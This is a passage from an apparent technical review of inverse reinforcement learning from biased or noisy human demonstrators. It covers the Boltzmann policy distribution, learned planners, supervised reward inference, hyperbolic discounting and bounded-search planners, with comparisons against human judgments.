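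Their alternative has no noise model. It keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator loses at most a stated amount. Its error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The drawback is that someone has to specify this limit for each demonstrator.

Giving worse demonstrators a lower β doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose one demonstrator with β = 5 nearly always takes the better of two actions, while others with β = 0.1 always take the worse one. By the formula in their proof, 95 of the others are enough to make the learner strongly prefer the worse action.

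### Putting the randomness on whole policies

The model that Laidlaw and Dragan built for persistent errors, the Boltzmann policy distribution, gives each policy π a probability that grows with its value:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Each action the learner sees makes some policies more likely and others less likely. Laidlaw and Dragan also give extra initial weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

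In the walk-to-work example, Laidlaw and Dragan give routes A, B and C values of 4, 5 and 1. After the person takes A for four days, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts B with 72% probability, while the Boltzmann policy distribution predicts A with 73% probability.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies that earn high rewards but differ from one another. They then trained a second network on simulated games to predict a player's next action from earlier actions. Neither step used human data. The method predicted people's actions in recorded games of Overcooked nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games.

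Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the ordinary Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the other two. It had therefore failed to beat random guessing on the full data partly because it predicted pauses poorly. Cooking partners trained with the new model outscored those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model in all three kitchens, although their teammate was a program that imitated people.

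Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work, but the closed-box example suggests how their model would affect it. Suppose a person either always takes the pear or always takes the apple, and has an 88% chance of having the policy that matches their preference. Seeing them take ten pears in a row then favors a preference for pears by 7.4 to 1, and further pears don't change the odds. An ordinary Boltzmann learner with β = 2 would reach odds of nearly 500 million to one. If the person actually prefers apples, both learners would infer the wrong preference, but the one using Laidlaw and Dragan's model would be much less confident because it counts the persistent mistake once instead of ten times.

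### From simulated biases to real ones

Chan and colleagues' learner already had the formula for a bias when it benefited from that bias. A designer working with real people has to find the formula or build a program that learns the planner from data. The learner's candidate rewards also always included the true one, which nobody can guarantee for a real person.

The most informative settings also may not match how real people behave. The best result for the illusion of control came at n = 0.1, where the demonstrator underestimates their control, although psychologists find that people tend to overestimate it. The simulations show that some biases can be informative, but not that common human biases are. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot, but this would need testing with real users.

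Real people also have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet. When Ghosal and colleagues tested two biases together, they used one combination at one strength. A simulated demonstrator also keeps its false belief however often it proves wrong, while a person who keeps sliding sideways on the ice will probably start to allow for it. The learner then has to infer a reward from someone whose bias changes during the demonstrations.

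## Simulations that learn the planner instead of assuming it

Chan and colleagues gave the learner a formula for each bias. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn both the planner and the rewards from data, to test how far data can replace assumptions about bias. Data can't replace all of them, because any reward function can explain the demonstrations when paired with some planner, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions that only weakly restrict which bias the demonstrator has.

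### What the added assumptions rule out

Their first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. The learner is given one demonstrator's behavior on many tasks with different rewards, and it searches for a single planner that explains all of it. The indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, would have to store a separate policy for every task. Formally, a list of stored policies is still one planner, and Shah told the podcast host Filan (2020) that he couldn't write down a version of the assumption that excludes it. In practice, the code uses one neural network for all tasks and penalizes large weights, which favors simple planners.

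This assumption does not rule out the sign-flipped pair, because a planner that minimizes reward is as simple as one that maximizes it and works the same way on every task. Shah and colleagues consider two ways to rule out the pair. One is to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which a minimizer is not. Assuming near-optimality also counts against the greedy planner, which ignores rewards more than one step away.

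The other option is to assume that the learner knows the reward for some tasks. If the demonstrator keeps walking to squares the learner knows are good, a minimizing planner predicts the wrong actions. A greedy planner also predicts the wrong actions once the walk crosses empty squares.

### A neural network that plans

The learner needs a planner that it can adjust gradually to fit the data. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which approximates value iteration on a grid. Suppose a move north works 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Its value depends on 0.8 times the value of the square to the north plus 0.1 times the value of each square to the side. A convolution computes the same weighted sum at every square of a map, so it can do this calculation for each action. The network then takes the maximum over the actions and repeats the process, ten times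 in this experiment.

The weights are free parameters, so the network can represent a false belief. Weights of 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015 would describe an overconfident demonstrator who hardly expects to slip.

The network f_θ takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Training reduces the cross-entropy between this policy and the demonstrator's:

L = −Σ_s Σ_a π(a|s) ln f_θ(a|s)

Gradient descent can reduce L by changing the network's weights θ, the reward, or both. Algorithm 1 first trains on tasks with known rewards, adjusting only θ until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behavior, biases included. It then freezes θ and adjusts the rewards on the remaining tasks until the network's policies match the demonstrator's.

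Algorithm 2 works without known rewards. It first simulates optimal agents with random rewards and trains the network to imitate them. It then uses this network to make a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together. The assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal enters only through this starting point. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption therefore depends on incidental choices, such as how long training lasts, and suggested penalizing departures from the optimal planner's weights instead. Shah agreed that a penalty was probably better and said that starting from an optimal planner was just the first approach that occurred to him.

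### What learning the planner gained

Shah and colleagues tested an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones. One was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one didn't foresee that it would give in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated one took a detour to avoid the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

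The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The learner got 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 also got the rewards for 7,000 of the grids and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward.

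For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and then inferred rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. They also tried an exact planner, which solves the soft Bellman equation directly. The last column of the table gives the researchers' own averages, and the other two columns give averages of the scores they list for individual demonstrators.

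| Planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact soft planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

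On average, both learned planners scored higher than both fixed assumptions, but much of the gain comes from finding out whether the demonstrator is noisy. A designer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and assumed optimality for the first six and Boltzmann noise for the others, would average 85.7%. Algorithm 2 improves on this by less than 1 point and Algorithm 1 by about 4. Nearly all of those 4 points come from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption.

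The results for demonstrators with false beliefs are disappointing. For the overconfident demonstrator, Algorithm 1 scored 82.1% without noise and 79.2% with noise, while the better fixed assumption scored 87.5% and 84.1%. For the underconfident demonstrator, Algorithm 1 scored slightly below the better assumption without noise and matched it with noise. Algorithm 2 came within about 2 points of the better assumption in all four cases. The network can represent a false belief about the dynamics, but there is little sign that learning one improved the inferred reward.

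The scoring method may partly explain this result. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality works well without noise because the learner only has to find the best square, which it can do whenever the demonstrator eventually gets there. An overconfident demonstrator often takes a more dangerous route to the same square. This benchmark therefore hardly penalizes a learner for misreading the route, though misreading it could matter a great deal on a task where the route itself also earns rewards.

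Starting from an optimal planner was essential. Without it, Algorithm 2 scored only 2.6%, and a variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards scored −3.9%. A random reward would do about as well, because the good and bad squares roughly balance. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, the alternating variant still predicted 56% to 64% of the demonstrators' actions, depending on the demonstrator. Algorithm 1, which did infer a reward worth optimizing, predicted about the same share, 55% to 63%.

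### Where the loss from approximation outweighs the gain

For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%, and Algorithm 2 scored 86.2%. (The appendix lists 86.2% for the alternating variant of Algorithm 2 and 88.5% for the version originally described.) Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors are much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that a designer may do better with an exact planner based on a slightly wrong model of the person.

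Without noise, the exact planner beat both algorithms for all six demonstrators, including the five whose biases it modeled incorrectly. It scored 97.5% for the overconfident demonstrator and 87.5%, its lowest score, for the short-sighted one. Learning the planner gave almost no improvement over a network that assumed optimality.

This conclusion does not hold when the demonstrators are noisy. The exact planner scored 8.7% both for the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise and for the noisy overconfident one. Algorithm 2 beat it for all six noisy demonstrators, and Algorithm 1 beat it for all but the underconfident one, where the difference was small.

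The exact planner probably failed on the noisy demonstrators because it assumed far fewer errors than they made, not because it calculated exactly. For every noisy demonstrator, it scored within 6 points of the network that assumed optimality, which seems to have failed for the same reason. An exact planner with a suitable β might have done well on both halves of the table, but the experiment didn't include one. The results do show that an exact planner can be useful when it is wrong about a systematic bias, but is nearly useless when it is wrong about the amount of noise.

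Some of the network's errors also came from its specific design. Shah told Filan that the network couldn't represent an optimal planner until he added a layer, and that ten rounds of value iteration were probably still too few.

### Learning the map from behavior to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues reran this benchmark with Supervised Reward Inference, a method that has no planner. It trains a network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward from behavior. On the grids it used 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for validation, no more labeled tasks than Algorithm 1 used. It scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on every one. The loss that Shah and colleagues measured was therefore avoidable, even when learning from data. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it came from approximating the planner first and then searching for a reward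 that fits it. Their result doesn't help Algorithm 2, which has no labeled tasks to learn from.

In the general version, one network f summarizes a set of recorded trajectories τ, and a second network g uses the summary to predict the reward of any state s. Training minimizes

E[(g(s, f(τ)) − R(s))²]

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward of state s across tasks in which people behaved this way. An assistant can do no better than to plan with that average, because a policy's total reward is a sum of state rewards and its expected total therefore equals its total under the average rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough labeled tasks and a flexible enough network, the method approaches this optimum whatever biases produced the behavior.

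The guarantee depends on people behaving the same way, and wanting the same kinds of things equally often, in the labeled tasks and afterwards. In the example of the closed boxes of fruit, suppose that 70% of the people who took pears in the labeled tasks preferred apples by 1 unit but had mixed up the boxes, while the other 30% preferred pears by 1 unit. The learner predicts that a new person who takes pears prefers apples by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units. An assistant that hands over an apple will be right 70% of the time, even though nobody told the learner about false beliefs. But if someone then replaces the boxes with glass ones, the assistant will keep giving apples to people who take pears, and it will usually be wrong.

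When that assumption holds, even absurd behavior can be informative. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal, but the demonstrations showed it circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace. On a scale where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no closer than at the start, robots trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for robots trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored below 0. In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations were only gestures toward the destination. Robots trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

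The method worked better on behavior that was consistently wrong than on behavior that was very noisy, because the learner can correct for a consistent error once it has seen enough examples. An ordinary Boltzmann learner handles heavy noise better than consistent errors.

These results required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the scores for the circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing. The inferred rewards were also unreliable in states that the labels didn't cover, and robots sometimes exploited the mistakes. Predicting the goal's location instead of a whole reward function worked much better with little data, scoring 0.76 on picking and placing with 80 tasks, but the designer has to know in advance that the reward depends only on a location.

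*GRAIL* (2026) applies the same idea to a short list of possible goals. It learns a separate policy for each goal from labeled demonstrations, then checks which policy best matches new behavior. In one test, the agent always chose the same one of several equally short paths to a goal, for example by going north before east. *GRAIL* could use this habit to help infer the goal after ten demonstrations per goal, while a method that assumed only optimality couldn't because it valued the paths equally.

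### Where known rewards could come from

Tasks with known rewards are the most direct remedy for an unknown bias, because the learner can observe a person's errors directly. How much it can learn from those errors depends on what it fits to them. Ghosal and colleagues fitted a single number, β. Other researchers have used such tasks to learn what a person believes about the dynamics, and Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that used the knowledge that drivers don't want to hit obstacles to estimate their skill. Shah and colleagues fitted an entire planner.

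All the rewards in the experiments by Shah, Schwarzer and their colleagues came from simulators. Shah told Filan that knowing a person's reward exactly was unrealistic. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If each ticket adds the same chance of winning a prize, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility, even if $200 isn't worth twice as much to them as $100. This would give a known reward on a known scale. But the method assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, which is a poor assumption for a study of people who misjudge them.

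An experimenter can also tell people what goal to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The learner must then assume that people show the same biases when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own. Shah and colleagues consider this reasonable for variations of one task but doubtful across different kinds of task, where people may rely on different rules of thumb. For example, a planner learned from how students schedule set exercises may poorly predict how they schedule a thesis.

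### Keeping a set of rewards

If no labels are available, a learner can avoid committing to one bias by keeping every reward under which the demonstrator does reasonably well. This is the approach of Kim and colleagues, whose grid with portals appeared in the previous section. With ε_k as the designer's bound on demonstrator k's loss, the set is:

{r : max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_k) ≤ ε_k for every k}

J_r(π) is the total reward of policy π under r. The definition does not depend on why the demonstrator falls short, so it covers slips, false beliefs and bad planning. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that even if every demonstrator is poor, this set can come close to the set of rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, as long as the demonstrators together rule out the wrong rewards.

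They also tried this on a small language model. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. After training on all five, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. Maximum entropy training averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The inference depends on the bounds, and a false belief makes them hard to set. Suppose the fruit demonstrator prefers apples by 1 unit, the largest preference the learner considers, and takes pears from the closed boxes 88% of the time. The demonstrator then loses 0.88 units per choice on average. A bound must be at least 0.88 to keep the true reward, but then it excludes no reward the learner considers, since a demonstrator who preferred pears would lose even less.

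When the boxes are closed, a correct bound on the demonstrator's error rate therefore allows every preference from 1 unit in favor of apples to 1 unit in favor of pears. When they are open, the demonstrator takes the wrong fruit 12% of the time, so a bound of 0.12 is correct and rules out any preference for pears stronger than 0.14 units.

The learner still has to act when it has only a set of possible rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, its algorithm finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m across the rewards in the set. It returns the midpoint (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2.

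In their example, a simulated person named Alice preferred one policy to another by 0.39. One demonstration and five comparisons left a range of possible values from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error of 1.64. The same midpoint rule estimates that apples are better by 0.43 units when the learner sees both open and closed boxes, with a maximum error of 0.57. With closed boxes alone, the estimate is 0 with a maximum error of 1, which correctly reflects that the learner has found out nothing.

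Kim and colleagues instead choose the reward in the set that most favors the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. This avoids selecting a constant reward, which always stays in the set because it makes every policy optimal. The rule adds the assumption that the demonstrators do better than the baseline, which is false for the closed boxes. A random chooser gets apples half the time and the demonstrator gets them 12% of the time, so the rule selects the strongest possible preference for pears, even though the set contains the true reward.

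A third option is to average over the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive a formula for the average reward and plan with it, as a compromise between planning with an arbitrary reward and planning for the worst one. They assume the demonstrator is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximizing. If the demonstrator has a false belief, the set may not contain the true reward, and averaging won't recover it.

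When nobody knows the right bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on held-out data. For the closed boxes, tightening the bound from 0.9 to 0.2 would remove the true preference for apples and keep every preference for pears, including the one that predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly.

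## Experiments that compare inferences about false beliefs and temptation with human judgments

In the simulations so far, researchers checked the inferred reward against a known one. Evans and colleagues instead showed the same short walks to their algorithm and to human judges, and compared the explanations. They assumed that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, such as choosing where to eat. The algorithm allowed for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and giving in to temptation.

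### Hyperbolic discounting and two ways to plan with it

The model represents temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). A larger k means the person discounts delayed rewards more strongly.

With k = 1 and the delay measured in days, a person who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, the person compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and plans to wait for the $110. On the 30th day, the person again compares 100 with 55, so they abandon the plan and take the $100. Someone with an ordinary discount factor γ never reverses like this, because each extra day of delay always multiplies the reward by γ.

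The formula doesn't determine how such a person plans, because they may or may not foresee the change of mind. A naive planner assumes that their later self will weigh the options as they do now. A sophisticated planner predicts their later choices correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. From the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive planner buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the naive planner goes home. A sophisticated planner sees this coming and never buys. (A third type, the resolute planner, sticks to the original plan and exercises.)

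Even if a learner is given the planner's type and the exact value of k, it may not be able to infer what is best for the person. Suppose a second person enjoys buying memberships (+1), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. As a naive planner, this person also values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so the two people behave identically, even if both make Boltzmann errors. Yet without discounting, the first person would gain 13 by buying and exercising, while the second should buy and go home. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity affects every reward in nearly every environment of limited length, unless the person's discounting over the first step matches the discount factor used to judge what is best.

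### An agent with five unknowns

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its reward function r, its belief p about the state of the world, its discount strength k, its rationality parameter β and its type Y. The type is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. For an agent that knows the state, the model is

P(a|s,d) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a,d))

Q(s,a,d) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q(s′,a′,d+1)]

Here d is how far ahead the agent is looking, and it is 0 when the agent actually acts. The two discounting types differ only in how they imagine the next action a′. The naive agent draws it from P(a′|s′,d+1), as if it would still discount rewards by their delay from today. The sophisticated agent draws it from P(a′|s′,0), which is how it will actually choose. An agent that is unsure of the state averages Q over its belief, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule when it makes a new observation, such as seeing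 that a shop is closed.

The learner infers all five unknowns together:

P(r,p,k,β,Y | actions) ∝ P(actions | r,p,k,β,Y) × P(r,p,k,β,Y)

Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range and computed the posterior on a grid of values. The posterior covers combinations of the unknowns, so it can represent a conclusion such as "either this person likes noodles and thought the shop was open, or the noodles don't matter."

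### Competing explanations of the same walk

The walks take place on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Branch D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and branch D2 is beside the shortest route to the café. A walker called Alice follows that route, then turns off and eats at D2. This is a poor choice whichever food she prefers, because D1 was closer if she wanted donuts and she was almost at the café if she wanted vegetarian food.

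An example with invented numbers shows how temptation explains Alice's route. Suppose a donut is worth 6, the café is worth 11 and k = 1, with D1 6 steps away, D2 7 and the café 9. At the start, the café's discounted value is 11/10 = 1.10 and D1's is 6/7 = 0.86, so Alice sets off for the café. When she is one step from D2 and three from the café, D2's discounted value is 6/2 = 3 and the café's is 11/4 = 2.75, so she stops for a donut. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in at D2, so she takes an 11-step detour to the café. The café's discounted value by that route is 11/12 = 0.92, which is still higher than D1's.

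This explanation works only if the café is worth between 8.6 and 12. Below that range, Alice would have gone to D1, and above it, she would have walked past D2. Similarly, in the model of Evans and colleagues, if Alice is naive, she must like the café more than the donut store, but not much more.

Noise could also explain Alice's path, but a walker erratic enough to go anywhere is unlikely to take any particular path. Someone who picked one of four directions at random at each step would take a given seven-step path only once in 16,384 attempts on average. Under the model, either Alice is naive or the noise is very high, and the relative probability of these explanations depends partly on how likely high noise was to begin with.

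Once the learner no longer assumes that Alice knows the town, a false belief can also explain her walk. Perhaps she wanted a donut and didn't know that D1 was open. In the invented example, a naive planner with this false belief ends up at D2 whenever the café is worth less than 12. If the café could be worth anything from 0 to 20, that covers 60% of the range, compared with 17% for a naive planner who knows about D1. Alice's walk therefore supports the false belief more than temptation, because the false belief fits more of the possible rewards, even though both explanations predict her path.

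Beth's detour is ambiguous if the noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. In the posterior, her belief about whether the shop was open and her reward for noodles depend on each other. If she was confident that it was open, her path is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, the path is equally plausible however much she likes them. A learner that assumed her beliefs were true would miss the noodle explanation.

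More episodes help because temptation has a consistent pattern. In the earlier case of two donut visits and one café visit, Beth's café visit is a detour, which is hard to explain if she prefers donuts. The model therefore favors the café, but with a probability of only 0.59 (± 0.05). This probability rises if the prior gives high noise a lower probability. A model without time inconsistency favors donuts instead and attributes the detour to noise, which makes its predictions about her future choices vague.

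### What the human judges inferred

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, which Evans and colleagues had chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study. For Alice, the explanations were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the café was too far. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. This shows that people find such explanations natural, but the setup had already made false beliefs and a plain preference for donuts less likely.

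In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes, didn't know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate, and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. For Alice, the two donut branches could now differ in quality, and for Beth, the noodle shop was closed. One participant wrote of the donut store that "the temptation was too much to fight." Others supposed the walker hadn't known about the closer branch or had expected the noodle shop to be open.

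Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other." For a comparable model score, they calculated how probable the walk was under each kind of explanation. An explanation counted as a false belief about the noodle shop, for instance, only if the agent gave the shop more than an 85% chance of being open. The same three categories scored highest for people and the model on both walks. This is a weak test, because with only four categories it shows only that "other" came last for both. False beliefs and preferences also scored above temptation, which is more informative and is expected if temptation needs a narrow range of rewards.

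In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits and one café visit. The café was favored in 54% (± 7) of their judgments, close to the model's 59%. The interval includes 50%, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. But it does count against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often.

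### Unfinished plans and random slips

Alice's plan fails because her priorities change along the way. Other plans fail because the person stopped thinking too early, as when someone leaves the house without their keys. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled this second kind of failure with a planner that searches only a limited number of states. It draws a search budget at random, looks for a promising place to go, walks there and only then plans again. During the search it chooses which state s to examine next with probability

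P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s,g)]/γ)

where c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s,g) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ is here the randomness of the search, not the discount factor. If the guess ignores locked doors, the planner can walk confidently up to a door without having fetched the key.

Such a planner makes its mistake once and then carries it out over many steps, whereas slips occur separately at each step. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with someone who leaves home without their keys and turns back. If the person turns back after one step, an observer might take that step for a slip, but if they reach the bus stop first, they more likely forgot the keys.

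Suppose people slip on 5% of steps, with each of the three wrong directions equally likely, so a slip in a particular direction has a probability of 1.7%. Suppose they also forget their keys on 5% of mornings and are equally likely to remember at each of the ten steps to the bus stop, so the probability that they turn back at a particular step is 0.5%. After one step back, a slip is about 3 times as likely as forgotten keys. After two, forgotten keys are 18 times as likely, because two slips in a row have a probability of only 0.028%. The probability of ten slips in a row is about 1 in 6 × 10^17.

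Alanqary and colleagues tested whether human observers reason this way. Their planner could search only a limited amount, slip while carrying out a plan, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. They compared it with versions that each lacked one of these errors, and with a Boltzmann planner that searches every possibility and errs only in its actions. The observers watched 16 animations of an agent walking through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. At several points, the observers chose the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. The researchers paid them more for giving the true goal a higher probability. The analysis included answers from 18 people.

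In one walk, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses the one key it is carrying on the first door without fetching the others, and gets stuck at the second. The observers and the limited-search model both inferred the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the observers knew that the agent could no longer reach the gem. The Boltzmann model instead gave more probability to a yellow gem that needed no key. It assumes a planner that searches everything, and such a planner would not waste the key if it wanted the red gem, so the mistake counts as evidence against that goal.

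Across all 16 walks, the limited-search model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the observers' average judgments. It matched people better than the other models on both kinds of planning mistake, those that locked the gem out of reach and those that forced the agent to backtrack. When the agent only slipped, models with action noise alone did slightly better. The researchers fitted each model's settings to these same judgments, but the limited-search model still did best under most other settings. The Boltzmann model's best β was the lowest of the six values they tried, so an even noisier version might have narrowed the gap.

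In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and the researchers analyzed answers from 27 people. When the agent built "paer," people guessed it was trying to spell "pear." The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap," which took fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's inferences again correlated highly with people's overall (0.86), but other models matched people slightly better on planning mistakes and slips. The Boltzmann model matched people well even on the planning mistakes, probably because the agents had to undo only one or two moves. This fits the calculation about the keys, in which a short detour looks much like a slip.

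In the earlier pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the gap was larger. With eight observers and ten walks, the limited-search model had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgments, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann learner. When the agent in one walk turned back to fetch a second key, the Boltzmann learner kept favoring the wrong gem because accidental backtracking is quite likely under its noise model.

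### Inferring how far someone searches

A model can infer a person's search limit along with their preferences. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that Boltzmann errors depend on how good an action is, not on how hard it is to discover. Suppose someone picks an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but picks the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though no longer than before. A Boltzmann model predicts no change in their choice. A model with a search budget can infer that the person prefers orange but couldn't find the way, so a hint would help.

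Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered the search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This was a favorable test because the agents searched exactly as the method assumed. In human chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a model that varied a different search setting. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games, which suggests that they reflect real differences in planning. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess results provide little evidence about how well the method infers an unknown reward. *More Than Irrational*, the work on imperfect memory, also reports simulations, in which its method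 recovered an agent's memory limits from fewer than 100 steps.

Researchers have since combined these sources of error in different ways. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one Boltzmann distribution for the choice of strategy and another for its execution, so a demonstrator can choose a good plan but carry it out clumsily. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a planner with limited search to infer goals from an open-ended range instead of a short list. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) keeps ordinary Boltzmann noise, which its developers acknowledge covers only non-systematic errors. Researchers still often test such models against human judgments. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), a planning model's inferences about an agent building with blocks correlated at 0.88 with people's inferences in a preregistered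 experiment.

### Whether the judges are right

Agreement with human judges supports a model as an account of how people explain behavior. It supports the model's conclusions about preferences only if the judges are right, and the model and the judges could agree because they share the same assumptions. Evans and colleagues recognize this problem and call for alternatives to human judgment as a standard. Their own experiments can't show whether the judges are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to compare with the judges' answers.

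The evidence on people's accuracy is mixed. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* found that participants did not expect others to choose perfectly, but people may still expect too much rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models' outputs reflect the human expectation that others will act rationally, which doesn't match how people act. Replacing human judges with a language model would therefore probably preserve this error.

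People can also be better at identifying goals than mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues asked observers about the last two animations they saw. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the block task, but observers in the block task correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Asking people to label errors may therefore produce worse data than asking them only about goals.

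The maze and block experiments have an advantage in that the researchers knew the agent's goal, but they also chose its mistakes and used only kinds that their model could represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a small test on real behavior, using 30 recorded attempts from each of five people. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, their algorithm's top guess was correct 79% of the time in the maze, with three possible goals, and 73% in the block task, with five. This is direct evidence that the algorithm can identify real people's goals without relying on anyone else's opinion, though only in puzzles with a short list of goals.

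Temptation is harder to test this way because the right answer is unclear. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time, there is no single standard for which policy is better. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted reward as the person's preference, which favors what Alice wanted when she set out for the café over what she wanted outside the donut store. This is a normative assumption that can't be inferred from her walk, though many people would agree with it.

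Asking Alice might not help either. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models a person who persistently underestimates their temptation and attributes its effects to other causes. In many stable situations, this person eventually learns to predict their behavior well. A test of whether people foresee their own choices would then classify this person as sophisticated, even though they are still wrong about why they make those choices.

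## Recovering a person's beliefs about dynamics: simulations and the Lunar Lander study

If a learner knows what someone is trying to do, it can use their mistakes to work out what they believe. In the earlier example of a risky route to a cash prize, with β = 1, the overconfident demonstrator's log odds of taking the route were 1.4. A learner that knows the prize is worth 6 and the safe option 4 can solve 6p − 4 = 1.4, where p is the chance of success the demonstrator believes in, and get p = 0.9. When the demonstrator later takes the same route to a goal of unknown value, the learner can use 0.9 instead of the real 0.5 and infer the right reward.

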